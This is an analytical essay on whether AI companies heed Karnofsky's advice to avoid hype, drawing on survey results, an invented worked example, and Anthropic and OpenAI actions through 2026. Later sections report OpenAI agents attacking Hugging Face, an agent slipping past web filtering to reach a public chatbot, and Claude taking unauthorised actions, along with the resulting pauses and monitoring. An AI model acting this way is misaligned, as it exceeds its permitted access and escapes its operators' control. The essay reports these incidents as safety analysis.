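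In an item called "Avoiding hype", Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should avoid releasing powerful models "in a way that is likely to create hype ...", for example by "overstating results or announcing them in attention-grabbing ways". Of the respondents, 86.3% agreed and one person (2.0%) disagreed. But only 33.3% agreed strongly, while most respondents agreed strongly with more than half of the practices on the list. The item's mean score of 1.18 ranked 40th of 50. The researchers called this moderate support "perhaps surprising".

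Staff of AI companies showed no sign of resenting the idea. They gave the item a mean of 1.24, compared with 0.82 among academics and 1.36 among people in civil society. The differences were not statistically significant, and the groups were small, with 25 company staff and no more than 13 people in either of the others.

The wording probably made it easy to agree, since few people will defend overstating results. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract phrasing raised agreement across the survey. The item is also narrower than Karnofsky's advice. A company that accurately demonstrated a startling new ability in a plain blog post would satisfy most readings of the item, but might still cause the hype and acceleration Karnofsky feared.

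Another item, "Avoid capabilities jumps", is closer to that fear. It was a recommendation that companies not deploy models "much more capable than any existing models". Its mean was only 0.64, the second lowest in the survey. Of the 37 people who answered, 56.8% agreed and 16.2% disagreed, the most disagreement with any item. The experts mostly wanted companies to be modest about a lead, but were much less sure that companies should give one up.

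More of the survey's respondents, 92.2%, supported releasing a model in stages, starting with few users. The survey described this as a way to gain confidence in a model's safety, so their support does not show that they wanted to limit excitement. One respondent suggested that companies demonstrate new capabilities to policymakers and the public before deployment, which is nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's default. Karnofsky was among the 33 respondents who let the researchers publish their names, but the answers were anonymous, so his rating of either item is unknown.

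### A worked example

The people running the standing process that Karnofsky wanted for questions about hype would need some way to compare launch plans. One simple method is to estimate how much time each plan would cost the world:

expected time lost = chance that rivals respond × months they gain × share that would not have happened anyway

The last term is there because rivals may have been about to speed up for their own reasons.

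Suppose a company has a model four months ahead of the public frontier. It can release the model now with a lot of publicity, release it now with little, or wait for a rival to match it. Since a rival would release a similar model in four months, an early release can bring the excitement forward by about four months at most, and should speed up AI progress by less than that.

The company must also weigh its other losses against the world's time. Suppose it judges that the sales, recruits, benefits to users and lessons from use lost in a four-month wait would together be as bad as losing 0.25 months of the world's time. Suppose it also judges that the smaller losses from a quiet launch would be as bad as losing 0.05 months. Every number in this example is invented.

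| Plan (invented numbers) | Chance rivals respond | Months they gain | Share that would not have happened anyway | Expected time lost, in months | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud release | 80% | 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Quiet release | 60% | 1.5 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wait for a rival | 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

On these numbers the company should wait. But if only 10% of the speed-up would not have happened anyway, the totals become 0.16 for the loud release, 0.14 for the quiet one and 0.26 for waiting, which makes the quiet release the best plan and waiting the worst. Waiting is the best plan only when that share is above 25%. Below about 7%, the benefit of keeping quiet no longer outweighs its small drawback, and the loud release becomes the best plan.

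The case for a quiet release also depends on rivals reacting less to it than to a loud one. If the product is new and easy to use, as in OpenAI's caution, they may react just as strongly. A quiet release then has no advantage, and the company should wait if the share is above about 17% and release loudly if it is below.

In the 2023 discussion, Christiano guessed that very powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The loud release in the invented example brings such AI forward by about three and a half weeks. That is near the top of his range for the most famous AI launch ever, so it is probably too high for an ordinary one.

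His critic in the discussion thought the damage was greater. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment, out of a total he guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion a year for AI. He thought each of these extra dollars would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of the money would go directly to building AGI. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made racing far worse. Christiano suspected that new people entering the field mattered more than the weeks lost. The formula leaves out these new people and any safety work that rivals drop to catch up.

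The share of a launch's effect that would not have happened anyway is the hardest number to estimate. In his 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky doubted that AI would slow much if careful people withdrew, which suggests the share is low. But *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, calls it a "dangerous argument" that pushing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. Conjecture's reason is that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, so an obvious idea can sit unused for years if nobody is competing to use it.

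Christiano expected that others would eventually have developed his method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He still argued that his work had made a difference, because in most of science and engineering the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner. That is a reason not to set the share at zero. But Conjecture's reason for a high share has become weaker since 2023, because AI companies now compete very heavily.

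A company that wants to launch a product has a strong incentive to believe that its rivals are about to do the same. It would do better to get an estimate of its rivals' timing from outsiders with good track records, as OpenAI did with its forecasters, and to ask them before it schedules the launch event.

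## What companies have done since 2023

By the time Karnofsky published his advice, ChatGPT had already started the kind of race he feared. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that OpenAI's competitors responded to the public's enthusiasm for chatbots by trying to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" to approve products faster. OpenAI had not published safety tests for GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, as detailed as those it later published for GPT-4, presumably, according to the paper, because customers were already using GPT-3.5.

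Google's green lane is a clear case of racing, because the company relaxed its checks for fear of falling behind. It is much less clear how much sooner very powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT, and Christiano guessed that the whole effect was only one to four weeks.

CSET focused mainly on costly signals, which are statements or actions that are more credible because the sender would lose money, reputation or political support by breaking its word. Its researchers' example was Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. They thought this showed a willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They were less impressed by OpenAI. Other researchers had liked the GPT-4 system card, but the excitement over ChatGPT overshadowed it as a sign of the company's commitment to safety.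 Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

### Anthropic's restraint in 2022

Anthropic gave its own account of the delay in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which it published 16 days after Karnofsky's post. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities".

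The delay was very close to what Karnofsky recommended, but he cannot have prompted it, because it began almost a year before his post. He may well have had it in mind, among other examples, when he said that companies had already made serious efforts of this kind.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude probably postponed the excitement over chatbots by a few months at most, because ChatGPT came out about half a year after Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic may have given up a large advantage by waiting, since Claude could have been the first chatbot that millions of people tried. The delay also did little at the time to show outsiders that Anthropic was holding back, because a company withholding a model looks much like a company that doesn't have one.

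In the same essay, Anthropic argued that it needed to build frontier models anyway. It thought the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence, and Anthropic expected to get it only by using such models. It admitted that this safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called its position "a balancing act".

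In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak found this unpersuasive because Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a company that says it will resist needs to explain how. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Events have supported his complaint about incentives more than his complaint about other labs.

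### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented its largest version, Opus, as an advance on the public frontier. Critics on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said that the company's leaders had given people the impression that it would not advance the frontier.

Most of the evidence for this is people's memories of conversations. One commenter discussed it at length with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in late October 2022, and came away believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones. As they understood it, Anthropic would wait for another company to raise the standard before catching up. The first two versions of Claude seemed to fit that policy. Another critic wrote that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given early investors and staff the same impression, and had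 never clearly acknowledged a change.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2023 disagreed. The employee wrote that colleagues had certainly talked about thinking carefully about when to release models, but that it had always been clear they were discussing strategy, not making a commitment. Someone replied that another staff member remembered the idea as widespread in 2022, before this employee arrived. The employee had seen what that staff member said and thought the reply misdescribed it.

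Anthropic's written statements support the employee. Its 2023 essay described what the company "generally" did and what it had done with one model, but made no promise about the order of future releases. The public commitments it planned to make concerned the safety standards it would meet before developing more capable systems. The remark about the gap is also weaker than it first looks, since a gap can shrink and still exist. A commenter on the forum copy, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, took the remark to mean that Claude had been ahead of the public frontier when it came out.

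The same commenter reported that an Anthropic employee had recently described the strategy as staying near the front of the pack, "but not at the actual front", to avoid making racing worse. The comment seems to have been written before Claude 3, so the later dispute could not have influenced it. The most likely explanation is that some people at Anthropic described a real intention, their listeners took it for a policy, and the company dropped the intention when it had a model good enough to lead. Anthropic would then have broken no promise, but investors and recruits who joined because of that intention still had grounds to complain.

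### The 2026 change to Anthropic's policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the commitments it had planned. The company pledged to stop training any model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new version relies more on regular risk reports, outside review and a roadmap for safety work. It also has recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

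An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

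Karnofsky had advised companies to keep their public commitments non-binding, so on that point Anthropic moved towards his advice. The old pledge was also about dangerous models, not publicity. But the executive's reason would excuse a company from almost any restraint that put it at a disadvantage. Competitors are most likely to be moving ahead quickly during a race, which is when Karnofsky most wanted somebody to hold back.

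### Whether restricted releases reduce hype

Anthropic did not open its Mythos-class models to general use until June 2026. By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Such narrow access seems to suit Karnofsky's purpose, but the companies had other reasons for it.

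On 2 June the US government issued an executive order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Officials had reportedly first wanted 90 days and shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Later that month OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, warned that restrictions of this kind could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. Karnofsky would presumably have welcomed the slowdown but worried about other developers catching up.

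A restricted release should reduce the sort of hype that ChatGPT caused, but it may increase hype among investors and governments. If a company tells them that a model is too dangerous for the public, they learn that it is powerful but cannot find out where it fails. Mythos drew attention from the White House, foreign-policy institutes and television interviewers, although presumably few of the people discussing it had used it. A company could avoid this by giving a model to its partners without announcing it, but then outsiders would not know to prepare for it.

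It is also unclear whether holding Mythos back cost Anthropic much. The company had other models to sell, and it made more than $11.5 billion in revenue from April to June, even though it restricted Mythos for most of that period. By CSET's reasoning, a restriction that costs a company little is weak evidence of its good intentions. Restricting Mythos could still have been the right decision, since the risk of cyberattacks is a good enough reason to keep a model from the public, but it isn't a good example of a sacrifice made to calm the race.

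### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026 and stopped some of its training. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company described these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

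The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed this could not happen when it wrote its safety case, the argument that the training was safe. The company stopped the run and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

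OpenAI did not give acceleration in Karnofsky's sense as a reason for either pause. In August it did worry about speed, writing that its ability to align and secure its models had to stay ahead of their capabilities, but it was concerned about what its own models might do during training. It did not mention hype or the possibility that its progress was pushing rivals to cut corners, although it had paid forecasters to study that possibility before launching GPT-4.

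The pauses may still have slowed AI. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The pauses had little effect on publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company still expected to release a new model soon and that only later releases would be affected. OpenAI had launched that model, GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September. That day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of the model had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

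Some people doubted the stated reasons for the August pause. In *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) quoted internet users who suspected it was fashionable marketing. Others wondered whether "safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders could hardly tell such an excuse from a real precaution. Liu also noted that OpenAI's investors were unhappy. The company's quarterly revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A company in that position has more to lose than usual by pausing, but also more use for an excuse. However, the incidents were real, and the attack on Hugging Face was too embarrassing for OpenAI to have been a publicity stunt.

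In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that had made OpenAI pause. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused too, suspending training in some environments after Claude took unauthorised actions. It wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

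### From restraint alone to restraint together

The companies increasingly asked for a way to slow down together. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses. The pseudonymous commentator Roon joked about a "success story" but hoped that companies would act before an incident next time. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused just after losing control of their own agents, which explains the timing better than the letter does.

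In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* then listed "pacing the frontier" among OpenAI's policy aims, through joint action by companies and new incentives from governments. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards adequate each time AI passed an agreed threshold, but they did not specify the first threshold. They argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

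In making these proposals, the companies accept much of Karnofsky's argument, since they would not ask for a way to gain time if they thought it had no value. But Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future*, and praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Governments have so far offered little support for these proposals. Asked about AI's dangers in September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In the meantime, a company can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up, and none of these proposals would prevent it from promoting its next launch less.

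### Famous theorems as demos

Some of the most impressive AI demos of 2026 were solutions to famous mathematical problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration dated 11 September, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using them as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because mathematicians want understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it.

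The medallists and Karnofsky both wanted companies to stop chasing spectacular results for their own sake, the medallists to defend their subject and Karnofsky because he was worried about catastrophe. His advice is harder to apply to a proof than to most demos. A proof excites investors, but it is also a lasting contribution to knowledge that anyone with the training can check, and it shows what AI can do more accurately than a staged video.

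### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That year, he told 80,000 Hours that he rated humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" out of ten. He said he would like most technologies to develop with far less regulation, but that AI was different because people were about to create the second species able to transform the world. He thought companies were simply racing to build AI as fast as they could to make the most money. Still, he gave things about a 50% chance of going well if people remained this reckless.

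He also thought his employer should care a lot about winning the race and staying at the frontier. Many people consider that attitude unethical in itself, and he agreed that it would be if AI development were like littering, where everyone would be better off if everyone stopped. But he thought many developers had no wish to stop, so he compared a safety-minded company competing with them to someone fighting off tigers in the wilderness, who isn't betraying any agreement by doing so.

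Anthropic defends its position by arguing that a responsible company can push its rivals to behave better, an idea often called a "race to the top". Events in 2026 give this some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar monitoring and both brought in the testing group METR to review their incidents. But both companies had suffered similar accidents, so they might have done the same without any rivalry. OpenAI also announced its pause first, while Anthropic was still explaining why it did not need one.

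Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to reduce the risk to a low level unless governments played an important part, because real confidence would require an end to racing and the same rules for everyone. His emphasis has changed since February 2023, when he asked careful companies to compete without speeding up the race more than necessary. He does not appear to have publicly revisited his advice about hype or said whether his new employer follows it.
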